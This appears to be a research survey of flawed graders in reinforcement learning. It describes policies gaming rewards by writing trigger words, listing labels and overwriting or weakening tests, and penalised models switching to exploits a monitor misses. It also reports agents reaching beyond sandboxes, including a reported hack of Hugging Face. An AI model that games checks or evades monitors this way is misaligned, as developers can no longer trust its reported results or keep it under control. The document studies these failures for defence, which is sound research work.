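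Rajan then added a gate that runs every new test on the correct solution before the judge sees it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected that solution. A developer who added such tests without this check would replace a grader that accepts some wrong patches with one that rejects the correct one. Discarding the bad tests without requesting replacements would have repaired three of the 11 tasks, and asking the model to try again raised that to nine. Prompts that pushed for more varied tests did no better than prompts that simply asked for more.

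Even the nine are less certain than they sound. The gate runs each new test on the correct solution but not on the wrong patch, so it relies on the judge's opinion that the test catches the patch. In Rajan's sample of eight, only one test could show whether such an opinion was right, and in that case it was. The patch is already available, so the gate could check the opinion by running the test on it.

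#### The opposite fault in the same benchmark

OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and stopped using the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan cites the 59.4% as pointing in the same direction as the 14 in 49, but the audit behind the 14 in 49 measured the opposite error, accepting wrong solutions.

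Both audits support the broad claim that the benchmark's scores are unreliable, but OpenAI's figure doesn't measure how often the grader accepts wrong answers. OpenAI looked at the tasks that models failed, and tests that are too lax make a task easier to pass, so its sample was unlikely to reveal many such errors.

### Environments in which an agent acts

Rajan reports that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, broke eight major agent benchmarks with 45 confirmed exploits, all caused by weak separation between the agent and the grading process. This count shows that the problem is common across benchmarks, but not how likely any one run is to involve an exploit.

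*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving a rate. It describes a system for training coding agents and reports how often rewards went wrong before the team added defences. Depending on the case, agents consulted stored records that could reveal the fix 4.6% to 20.5% of the time, and edited the test files 2.4% to 19.4% of the time. In 1.9% of cases the agent downloaded the official fix. In a further 2.5%, the grader itself installed the official solution before running the tests, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done.

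Du and colleagues don't give sample sizes for these rates or explain what separates the low end of each range from the high end. The rates are better read as how often a pass stops being good evidence than as false-positive rates, because an agent can read a project's records and still write its own fix, and some legitimate repairs involve changing a test. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which scripts graded agents that use software tools, and exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3% across 13 leading models. The grader was of the same kind throughout, so most of that spread presumably comes from the models.

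### Language models as judges

Developers use language models to grade answers that no program can compare, and to recover correct answers that a rule-based grader has rejected. Huang and colleagues tested the second use by giving several judges only the responses that the Hugging Face grader had rejected, about 17% of which were correct. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose model, accepted 54% of the correct responses, but 34% of all the responses it accepted were wrong.

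A judge can produce such a result while accepting only a small share of the wrong responses. Out of 1,000 of these responses, 170 are correct, and the judge accepts about 92 of them. If it also accepts about 47 of the 830 wrong responses, or 6%, a third of its acceptances are wrong. On the full set of responses, most of which were correct, no more than 5% of the same judge's acceptances were wrong. A policy early in training on hard problems gives mostly wrong answers, so the mix its grader sees may be closer to the 1,000 responses here than to the full set.

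Those were honest mistakes. Huang and colleagues also wrote answers designed to mislead. They took 471 problems and paired each with wrong answers of 13 types, such as a lone bracket, a string of gibberish, or a sentence assuring the judge that the answer is correct. They published detailed results for six of the types and 16 judges, a few of which appear here:

| Judge | Lone symbols accepted | Misleading opening accepted | Highest of the six types |
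|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 20.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 4.5% | 37.8% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Using a larger model helps but isn't enough, as the two 72B models show. Training a model to grade doesn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B by training a general model on examples of correct grading. Its accuracy on ordinary responses improved, and at least 95% of the answers it accepted were right. But its rate of accepting wrong answers with a misleading opening rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. xVerify, also trained to grade, resisted nearly all the misleading text. It gives its verdict directly, while most of the other judges write out their reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues suspect that misleading text can steer that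 reasoning.

Qwen2.5-72B looks safe in this test, but Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which it had an average false-positive rate of 66.8% on single symbols and stock opening phrases, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. One judge in that literature approved a response that contained only a colon. The two studies used different texts and instructions, so both results can be right. A model has no single false-positive rate that someone could look up, because the rate depends on the prompt around the model and on what the researchers tried.

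Some judges reject correct answers at a higher rate than they accept wrong ones. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based grader accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi also report a specialised model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Using several judges helps less than one would hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

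### Why the false-positive rates are lower bounds

More searching can only raise the count of confirmed exploits. In Rajan's audit, two more rounds with the same model raised the number of flagged tasks from nine to 14. Rajan therefore reads the 29% for SWE-bench Verified as "at least 28.5%" for an attacker of that strength. R2E-Gym got only one round, so its 25% comes from a weaker search.

This holds only if the accepted answers really are wrong. Zhang's 15.3% includes correct programs that failed a faulty test, so it isn't a lower bound. The share left after review is a lower bound for the programs Zhang examined. A bound for one set of tasks doesn't carry over to others, since projects with better tests than astropy or Django may have fewer exploits than Rajan found.

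Studies of ordinary responses do not search for exploits, and a policy in training may give wrong answers that pass much more often. Even for ordinary responses, finding no accepted wrong answers can be weak evidence that a grader is reliable. If a grader rejects all of 100 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. For three exercises in Zhang's data, the audit found no program that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. However, at most four of the 16 programs for each exercise had passed the original tests, and zero failures out of four is compatible with a true failure rate of 60%. When training later produced many more programs for these exercises, over half of those that earned the reward failed the extra tests.

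The answers being graded also change as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without an answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. An audit using a weak model's answers would have missed most of the problem. The false-positive figures in the table below are therefore lower bounds for the tasks and answers each study covered, apart from the exceptions already noted for MBPP and agents' shortcuts.

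| Grader | Usual error | Measured rate | Size of study | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching, mathematics | Rejects correct answers | At most 1.2% of accepted answers wrong; 5–22% of correct answers rejected | One model's responses, from a set of 8,000 | Huang and colleagues |
| About three tests per exercise, MBPP | Accepts wrong programs | 15.3% of accepted programs fail extra tests; about half of such failures in training were real errors | 378 exercises with 16 programs each; 2,821 failures reviewed | Zhang |
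| Project tests, SWE-bench Verified | Accepts wrong patches | Exploit found for 14 of 49 tasks | Two projects, three rounds of search | Rajan |
| Project tests, R2E-Gym | Accepts wrong patches | Exploit found for 4 of 16 tasks | Six projects, one attempt per task | Rajan |
| New tests written by a model | Rejects correct patches | 65 of 105 tests fail the correct solution | 11 tasks | Rajan |
| Agent environments without defences | Rewards shortcuts | 1.9–20.5%, depending on the shortcut | Not stated | Du and colleagues |
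| Language models shown misleading text | Accepts wrong answers | 0–77.9%, depending on the judge and the text | 471 problems, 16 judges | Huang and colleagues |

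## Whether training finds the wrong answers a grader accepts

A wrong answer that a grader would accept does no harm if the policy never submits it, because training reinforces only what the policy writes. The audits show that many graders would accept such answers. Whether training finds them depends on how often the policy produces one by chance and how often it actually solves the task.

### How many rewarded answers are exploits

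Suppose a policy hits an exploit on 1% of its attempts. If it solves the task on 10% of attempts, the grader accepts 11% of them, and exploits make up 1/11, or 9%, of the rewarded answers. If it solves the task on only 0.1% of attempts, exploits make up 1/1.1, or 91%. The flaw in the grader is the same in both cases. When a policy gives a correct answer with probability $c$ and an exploit with probability $h$, the exploits' share of rewarded answers is

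$$q = \frac{h}{h+c}.$$

The case for training on easily checked tasks is strongest when the tasks are hard to solve, but $c$ is then small, so a minor flaw in the grader can supply most of the reward. In GRPO, with eight answers per group and a 0.1% success rate, about 8.5% of groups contain an accepted answer. In roughly nine out of ten of those groups, every accepted answer is an exploit, so the update favours only exploits.

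Training can raise or lower $q$. Suppose a policy chooses among three options (a correct answer, an exploit, and a wrong answer that the grader rejects), and training adjusts a separate score for each. Under the growth condition that Moya and colleagues derive for idealised training, the exploits' share of accepted answers grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. Each update raises an accepted option's score in proportion to how often the policy picks it, so the more common accepted option gains share. By the time the grader accepts 99% of answers, exploits make up about 0.4% of accepted answers if they began at 9%, and about 99.9% if they began at 91%.

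A language model uses the same parameters to produce all its answers instead of keeping a separate score for each, so an update that makes correct answers more likely can make exploits even more likely. The condition includes a term for this effect. Moya and colleagues simulated small problems in which exploits started at 10%, 30% or 50% of accepted answers. Correctness improved from the 10% start, rose and then fell from the 30% start, and fell throughout from the 50% start, so starting with exploits below half of accepted answers isn't safe in general.

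In the experiment with a small language model, correct answers and exploits each made up 30% of answers at the start, but training came to favor copying a flawed hint. In the three-option case, an even split would stay even. Training probably favored copying because the same habit works on every prompt, while answering correctly requires applying the rules to each one.

### Weak tests that did little harm

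Zhang's audit found that 15.3% of accepted MBPP programs failed extra tests. Zhang also ran a training experiment, which such audits leave out, and registered the design before collecting the main data. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps. Five copies earned reward by passing the original tests and five by passing the extra ones, with everything else the same.

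The copies that trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others, but had nearly the same ability. Zhang scored every copy with extra tests on 292 exercises outside the training set, and the copies trained on the original tests finished 0.20 points behind. The upper confidence bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Both versions did better than the untrained model.

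The model didn't learn to collect more undeserved reward either. Among rewarded programs, 14.5% failed the extra tests early in training and 15.2% failed them late in training. Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. That negative result is solid for one model, but for the other, the experiment would have missed a rise of about four points roughly 63% of the time.

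This happened even though the reward favoured wrong programs in places. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests. On exercises that the audit had flagged beforehand, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other exercises. The audit's later review found that about half of those failures were real errors.

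Zhang's explanation is that the tests failed to weed out mistakes the model already made. On 9 of the 11 exercises with the most persistent errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' falsely accepted programs as among the trained models'. On the exercise with the most such errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong on review were different. They looked like genuine attempts to solve the exercise, with no shared trick that training could spread to other exercises.

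The one hint of damage is that the copies that trained on the extra tests finished 1.6 points ahead on 47 held-out exercises with weak original tests. But five exercises account for 60% of that gap, and one of the other two models gave the opposite result.

The selection arithmetic also suggests that this was a mild setting. The model passed about half the time during training, so honest work earned plenty of reward. Zhang makes no claims about larger models, longer runs or harder tasks.

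### Triggers that policies learned to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) started with a perfect grader for decimal arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They made it accept certain wrong answers as well, then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model against each version to see how the errors affected training. Before this training, the model solved 20.6% of problems on its first attempt.

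| Wrong answers the grader also accepted | Success after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
| Any within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Any containing the word "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Any containing the word "python" | 0.6% |

The two words are equally easy to type, but the policy learned a different way of answering with each. With "Certainly", it wrote the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Every answer with the word earned the reward, so getting more sums right earned nothing extra, and the policy's success levelled off. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code and then made up the code's output. The same happened with a 7-billion-parameter model from another family, whose success fell from 93.5% to 2.0% with "python".

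To find out what separates the two outcomes, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase they measured how often it appeared before training, and whether answers containing it did better or worse than other answers to the same problem. Four of the phrases show the range:

| Phrase that earned the reward | Answers containing it before training | Those answers compared with others | Success after training |
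|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | Worse | 2% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | Better | 68% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | Worse | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | Better | 72% |

"Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving anything. "Let me verify" also appeared with worse answers, but it was rarer, and it faded as the policy learned to do the arithmetic. In both cases, exploits started out as less than half of the accepted answers, so based on the three-option case, both should have faded. "Reason step by" didn't, probably because it is a single habit that earns reward on every problem, like copying the hint.

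An exploit also has to earn reward reliably. When the grader accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the policy stopped using the exploit and learned almost as well as with a perfect grader. Gupta and Joshi explain that the "python" answers no longer had enough of an advantage over the others. Drawing fresh tests for each submission also makes exploits less reliable.

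The same flaw can also ruin training for one policy and have no effect on another. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", and it trained as if the grader had no flaw. A developer who had tested the grader with that model would have missed the flaw.

### Listing labels instead of finding rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that needed no planted trigger. Each task describes some trains and their cars, labels each train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The grader only tests whether the submitted rule gives the right labels for those trains. Some models submitted a list of the labels instead of a rule ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound", and so on). Others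 submitted something in the form of a rule that only named each car individually.

To count these cases, Helff and colleagues graded every submission twice, the second time after renaming all the trains and cars. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list doesn't. They ran 1,000 tasks per model, and the table shows some results for the 250 hardest. The last column applies the selection arithmetic to their counts.

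| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Tasks passed with a list | Lists as a share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0% |

Almost none of the answers that the grader accepted from GPT-5 nano on these tasks were rules. GPT-4o was even worse at finding rules but never submitted a list, so failing at the task isn't enough to produce exploits. Helff and colleagues found lists only among models that had probably been trained with RLVR. They had to presume which OpenAI models had been, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods. Across all models, about 460 of the roughly 500 lists came from the harder half of the tasks.

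These counts come from finished models, so they don't show that RLVR caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues tested whether it did by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one against the label-checking grader and the other against the grader that renames the trains. For about the first 250 steps, the copy trained on label checking scored about the same under both graders, so a developer who stopped at step 200 would have concluded that the flaw didn't matter. After that, its training reward kept rising while its score with renamed trains levelled off, and by the end the gap was 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained with renamed trains never developed a gap.

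Other studies that Gupta and Joshi review show that the time a policy takes to find an exploit varies widely. In one, researchers planted eight biases in a language-model judge, and policies began exploiting six of them after 68 to 478 steps but never exploited the other two. In a second study, with a different judge, five of ten runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into submitting empty answers, which they settled on within about 170 steps. In a third, 94% of a policy's answers ended up being just the words "Thought Process:", which its judge accepted.

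### Whether stronger models reach more

A stronger policy solves more tasks, which shrinks the exploits' share, but it may also manage exploits that a weaker policy couldn't. GPT-5 submitted far fewer lists than the smaller models in its family, so in that case the gain in honest solutions mattered more. More reasoning had the opposite effect. GPT-5 mini submitted no lists at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high, even though it also solved more tasks as effort rose.

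More reinforcement learning also seems to lead to more exploits. OLMo-3 32B, an open model, submitted no lists, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer RLVR phase, submitted 13. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, compared DeepSeek-V3 with a sibling that had gone through reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for the sibling. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence about one model family. It draws no general conclusion about size, because models that differ in size may also differ in training, prompts, architecture and the tasks chosen to test them.

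Model size alone doesn't determine whether training finds an exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) let models overwrite the program that tests their work. Gupta and Joshi report that two of eight models learned this exploit from reinforcement learning alone. When models first trained on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained the exploit, two of six adopted it within 100 steps. Both were Qwen models, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as large, barely used it. *Countdown-Code* also found exploits less often on harder programming problems, apparently because the exploit is harder to carry out on them. The opposite happened with the trains, where writing a list took no more skill on a hard task than on an easy one.

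When the grader is itself a language model, stronger policies also make mistakes that are harder for it to spot. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a judge without an answer key caught wrong answers at a rate of 0.68 when a weak model wrote them, but only 0.17 when a strong model did. The rate also fell with a judge of 235 billion parameters and when the judge was given different instructions. The judge therefore accepts 32% of the weak model's wrong answers and 83% of the strong model's, so the weak model would have to be wrong 2.6 times as often as the strong one for the judge to accept the same number of wrong answers from each. But the study used fixed sets of answers and trained no policy, so the models' answers had not adapted to the judge.

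Zhang found something similar with two recent large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, acting as judges. Each judge's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen wrong one that had passed the original tests, so 0.5 is guessing. The two judges scored 0.89 and 0.79 on wrong programs from small models, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on wrong programs they had written themselves. Having each judge read the other's programs instead made little difference, which suggests that the large models' errors are harder for any judge to detect. This was an exploratory test on one set of exercises, and most of the judges' remaining advantage over guessing may come from recognising which exercises have weak tests.

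The exploits available to an agent also depend on what it can reach. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in response to a benchmark task, which suggests that an agent's reach can extend beyond its sandbox. The same blog describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model then cheated in other graded tasks but behaved normally elsewhere, unless the researchers made it clear that a grader was present. If that result holds more widely, $h$ isn't fixed separately for each task, because a policy that learns to look for exploits in one environment will be more likely to find them in the next, including flaws it would never have found by accident.

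### The kind of error and its rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it makes it. Random errors are a useful comparison. Suppose a grader accepts each wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects each correct one with probability $\rho^-$, regardless of what the answer says. Then a correct answer earns on average

$$J = (1-\rho^-) - \rho^+$$

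more than a wrong one. As long as $J$ is positive, training still favours correct answers, only more weakly. In one study the researchers flipped the reward on 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without errors.

The "python" grader has a $J$ close to 1 at the start of training, because few wrong answers contain the word. By this measure it looks much better than a grader that accepts half of all wrong answers at random. But training with the "python" grader brought success down to 0.6%, while training with the random one left it at 82.2%. A policy can learn to write "python" in its wrong answers, but the random grader accepts half of them whatever they contain.

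Training can give worse results when the grader accepts fewer wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepts values within a certain distance above or below the right answer with one that accepts errors on only one side. The one-sided grader accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, but training against it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the policy to guess consistently high or low.

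The rate still matters within each kind of error. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4 there, which should mean only slower learning. In some set-ups, random errors also lowered models' final accuracy. Whether an error is of the harmful kind also depends on the model being trained, as the model that never wrote "python" shows. The distinction explains results well after the fact, but to apply it beforehand, a developer has to predict what the policy will learn to write.

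The evidence also comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were mathematical, several central results each come from a single run, and the survey found no training studies of graders for agents. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model from another family and saw the same pattern, including the collapse with "python", which makes it less likely that the harmful cases occur only in small models. Zhang's reassuring result has no such check, because no model in that training experiment had more than 1.5 billion parameters.

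## Whether finding and repairing exploits can replace a guarantee

A developer who can't prove a grader sound can still search for exploits before training, fix the ones they find, watch for others during training, and repeat. But finding no exploits in a round doesn't show that the grader has none, because the search may have missed them.

### What an empty search proves

Suppose a developer draws 300 answers from a policy, labels each one by hand, and finds no exploit. If the policy submits an exploit with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which an empty search would happen only 5% of the time:

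$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n independent attempts turn up no exploit, the 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 attempts the bound is 1%. A search of that size would almost certainly have found an exploit that made up 2% of answers, but would have missed one that made up 0.5% about 22% of the time.

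Suppose the policy hits an exploit once in a million attempts. The 300 attempts have a 0.03% chance of revealing it. A training run of ten million attempts will hit it about ten times on average, and the chance that it never comes up is about 1 in 22,000. To be 95% confident before training that exploits are rarer than one in a million, the developer would need three million attempts without finding one. In general, to be equally confident that a run would hit exploits less than once on average, the developer needs a search three times as long as the run, with a reliable label for every answer the grader accepts.

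Once the policy has hit the exploit, training raises its rate above one in a million. If the exploit is the only answer in a GRPO group of eight that passes, it gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven answers get −0.38 each. If six correct answers also pass, the exploit gets only +0.38. Training therefore pushes seven times as hard towards the exploit when every other answer fails as it does when six others pass.

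The bound also applies only to the source of the answers. Egashira and colleagues had one model that never wrote "python", and a developer could have checked three million clean answers from it without learning anything about the model that collapsed. A policy also becomes a different source after another hundred training steps. Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits did not reveal how severe the misalignment was in models that later gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It has since added tests that target such behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

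A developer can search harder by having a model write exploits on purpose, as Rajan did. This finds far more exploits per attempt, but the 3/n rule no longer applies, because the attempts aren't a sample of what the policy will write. If the search finds nothing, the developer knows only that this attacker found no exploits with this budget.

### Fuzzing a grader

Fuzzing means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs to see which ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed graders for arithmetic answers, short Python functions, and tool calls written in JSON, a text format for structured data. Ray wrote a faulty grader and a strict one for each task, then generated known kinds of wrong answers, such as a response that mentions the right number but concludes with a different one, or a function that prints the expected result instead of returning it.

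Adding one check at a time to the faulty graders showed which repairs mattered:

| Task | Wrong answers accepted at first | Still accepted after each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Marked final answer: 28. No contradictions: 28. Tighter number comparison: 0 |
| JSON tool calls | 437 of 500 | Tool name: 374. Argument values: 187. No extra fields: 124. No duplicate fields: 62. Exact format: 0 |
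| Python functions | 55 of 100 | Returned values only: 26. Hidden tests: 0 |

Ray cautions that the zeros cover only the generated cases, not every possible answer. They are unsurprising, since the same person chose the faults, the wrong answers and the checks. The JSON and Python sets also contained no correct answers, so a grader that rejected everything would have scored just as well on them. When Ray replayed the answers through existing tools, for example, a standard JSON validator rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

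The replay also found a real weakness in math-verify, a widely used grader for mathematics, which accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on how strictly the task's author wants the answer presented. A stricter grader accepted none of the ten and still accepted all 40 correct answers, though it could parse only 76 of the 100 responses, while math-verify could parse 90.

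Exploits of this kind are easy to find from the reward alone. Ray's search picked answers from a fixed pool, using only whether each one passed. It found an exploit in the faulty JSON grader within two tries in 98 of 100 trials, and within four tries in the other two. The pool was designed to contain many exploits, so these numbers don't predict how fast a language model would find one. But the whole procedure ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and a policy can't learn to exploit the faults it catches.

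### Retraining a judge on the tricks that fooled it

When the grader is a language model, a developer can't close a gap by adding a line of code, so the usual repair is more training. Gupta and Joshi review a study in which researchers searched a judge's output probabilities for short strings that change its verdict from "no" to "yes", then retrained the judge on wrong answers containing those strings. Over ten GRPO runs, the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less sharply, from 168 to 40, because a few very bad runs had raised the original average. The retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that the researchers had seen on two datasets.

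The researchers then repeated the search against the retrained judges. New strings got between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers accepted.

Whether that is good enough depends on the policy. One that solves 60% of its tasks gains nothing from a string that works 31% of the time, and in Egashira and colleagues' experiment the policy stopped using "python" when it earned a reward only half the time. A policy that solves 2% of its tasks, however, would earn more than four times as much reward from a string that works 8.75% of the time. Gupta and Joshi report no second round of retraining, so we can't tell from their study whether the rates would keep falling.

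### Watching the run

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team repaired its training set-up for coding agents at several points, starting with the tasks. A language-model agent explored each task's files and tests and judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. Against human labels, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 90% on clarity but at most 81% on whether the tests matched the instructions.

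Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be badly made. Training on such tasks is wasteful and also dangerous, because if the model cannot produce a correct answer, $c$ is zero in the formula for the exploits' share of reward, and every rewarded answer is an exploit. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

The Qwen Team had already deleted later changes from the projects' stored histories, since those could reveal the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed how agents behaved in the hardened environments. Runs that tampered with the testing machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs. Runs that retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time but made up only 4.3% of all runs. The team interprets the low pass rate for tampering as a sign that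 the hardening worked. That is plausible, though agents may also tamper mostly when they are already failing.

For the tricks that remained, the team built a monitor, a program that reads the record of each run and compares it with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original fix. A match reduces the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent examines a sample of runs, favouring those that passed or set off the monitor, and adds any recurring new trick to the list. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed with and without the monitor:

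| Benchmark | Passed, nothing flagged: without → with monitor | Passed, but flagged: without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 |

The overall pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, while the share of passes that looked honest rose from 58% to 99%. In its introduction, the Qwen Team credits the quality judge as well as the monitor, but this comparison varies only the monitor.

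The same monitor set the penalties and counted the exploits. A run that used only tricks missing from the list counted as clean, so the measured improvement would have been the same if the policy had just switched to such tricks. The reviewing agent makes this less likely, but it is also a language model and has its own blind spots.

### When a penalty moves the exploit

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) also observed that kind of switch in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the Countdown game, which asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number and uses each given number once. The model returns a solution and a test function, and earns the reward if the solution passes the test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that each number appears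 once, or by swapping in an easier problem. The researchers used a monitor that recognised only the replaced test.

Penalising flagged answers stopped the model from replacing the test, but it deleted the rule instead on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the monitor would have counted no exploits.

This set-up is harsher than the Qwen Team's. The monitor had a permanent blind spot, and the model had already seen examples of cheating, so it cheated on 4.7% of attempts before reinforcement learning began. The experiment shows that flagged cheating can fall to zero while a quarter of answers are still exploits, though it doesn't show that a similar switch lies behind the Qwen figures.

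Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT, which adds two small sets of new parameters to the model, RETAIN and FORGET, and keeps both active while the model works on its tasks. If a monitor flags an answer as an exploit, the answer updates only FORGET, at double strength. Otherwise, it updates both sets. The researchers delete FORGET after training. Flags never lower the reward, so the policy gains nothing by switching to a trick that the monitor misses.

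Before the deletion, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, all cheating was close to zero, including the kinds the monitor couldn't recognise. The model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's in a version of the game where cheating was impossible. When the researchers ignored the monitor and updated both sets on every answer, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts after they deleted FORGET.

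The final GRAFT model runs without FORGET, so Ward and colleagues also train it without FORGET, in a separate "anchor" environment that doesn't admit the exploits. For the Countdown game, they used LeetCode programming problems. A developer therefore needs at least one environment with a grader they trust. In six smaller experiments, the researchers instead reused the flawed environment and applied a penalty only while FORGET was off. Their largest test, with a 32-billion-parameter model, trained on a fixed collection of recorded runs, so it doesn't show what happens when a model of that size explores during training. They say GRAFT "may be a promising approach".

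### The case for living with exploits

GRAFT belongs to a family of methods that accept a flawed grader and try to limit the damage. The argument for them is that a grader can have flaws as long as honest work is the easiest way to earn a reward. Some evidence supports this. Zhang's leaky tests inflated the reward without hurting the model. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation result within two points of a clean run. In the same study, flipping the rewards of only 10% of individual answers lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points, so errors that look harmless can still do damage.

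A developer can look for exploits during training by inspecting the rewarded answers. If a policy solves a task 2% of the time and hits an exploit 0.1% of the time, exploits make up about 5% of accepted answers. Labelling 63 accepted answers then gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one exploit, whereas the developer would have to draw about 3,000 attempts before training for the same chance. The labels have to come from a source other than the grader, and the checks have to be frequent, since some policies settle on an exploit within a couple of hundred steps. Exploits can also appear after a period without any. In one study, a policy that could overwrite its own evaluator failed in its early attempts, stopped trying, and later succeeded.

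Occasional access to a perfect grader helps only partly. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues alternated a flawed grader with a perfect one. Using the perfect grader every ten steps turned a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Another method, which Anthropic calls inoculation prompting, changes what the model learns from cheating. Developers tell the model in training prompts that cheating is allowed, then remove that permission afterwards. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic turned to this method because blocking every exploit is technically difficult. In Anthropic's experiments, a model that learned to cheat under strict prohibitions also became more likely to lie and to sabotage work, while a model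 with permission cheated without picking up those habits. In Ward and colleagues' Countdown experiment, inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

Those wider habits are the strongest reason against tolerating exploits. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) after the incidents involving real computer systems, and ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* gives the details. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of exploits while training Claude Mythos Preview and undid three days of training. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and reviewed the environments, flagging more than 10% of them for exploits, broken tasks or faulty configuration.

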